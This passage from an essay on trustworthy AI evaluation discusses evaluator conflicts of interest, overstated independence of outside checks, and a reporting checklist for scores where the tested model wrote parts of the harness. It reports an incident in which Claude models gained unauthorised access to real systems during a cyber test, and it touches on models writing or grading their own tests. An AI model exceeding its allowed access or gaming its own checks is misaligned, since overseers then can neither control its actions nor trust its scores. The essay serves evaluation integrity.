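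Developers also choose their evaluators and may pay them. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if it has full access and no one edits what it writes. Anthropic announced in September that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

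A developer's summary can also make an outside check seem more independent than it was. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment" of how much the models speed up AI research. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, so the two assessments agree partly because they draw on the same data.

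Outside evaluation software can also have faults, and these sometimes have worse consequences than a wrong score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards for the test, and a configuration error in another organisation's test environment connected them to the internet. An outside harness therefore needs the same checks as one the model wrote.

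### What a report of a self-run score should state

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on evaluations "someone built". It also separates safety evaluations, which measure how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, from capability tests. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports, as biologists do with any experiment. A reader of a self-run score needs to know both, as well as who built each part of the evaluation, because the same measurement is better evidence if the tested model did not write the measuring code.

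The problems described so far suggest a short list of facts to report:

1. The claim that the score is meant to support, and what the evaluation actually measured.
2. Each part of the evaluation that the tested model wrote, repaired, operated or graded, and who reviewed that work.
3. The exact versions of the model, the agent harness and the evaluation harness, and the date on which the evaluator froze them.
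4. The number of passes, fails and errors, the number of runs, and the margin of error.
5. Whether anyone used the final tasks to revise the harness or to choose between versions, and how many attempts and tokens each task received.
6. The results of the scorer checks, and the grader's error rates on the tested model's own outputs.
7. What the agent could access during the runs, who or what read the logs, how many of them, and how the score counts runs with copied answers.
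8. Any outside check, including which parts it replaced, what the evaluator could see, who paid, and who could edit or redact the result.

In the invented example, the fourth item alone would have corrected the score from 80% to 76%. Readers would have learned from the second item that the model wrote both the tasks and the tests, and from the seventh that nobody had read the logs. They could not have worked out the right score from those two facts, but they would have known which checks to ask for. A developer can also report nearly all of this for a confidential test of dangerous capabilities, since none of the items requires revealing a task or an answer.
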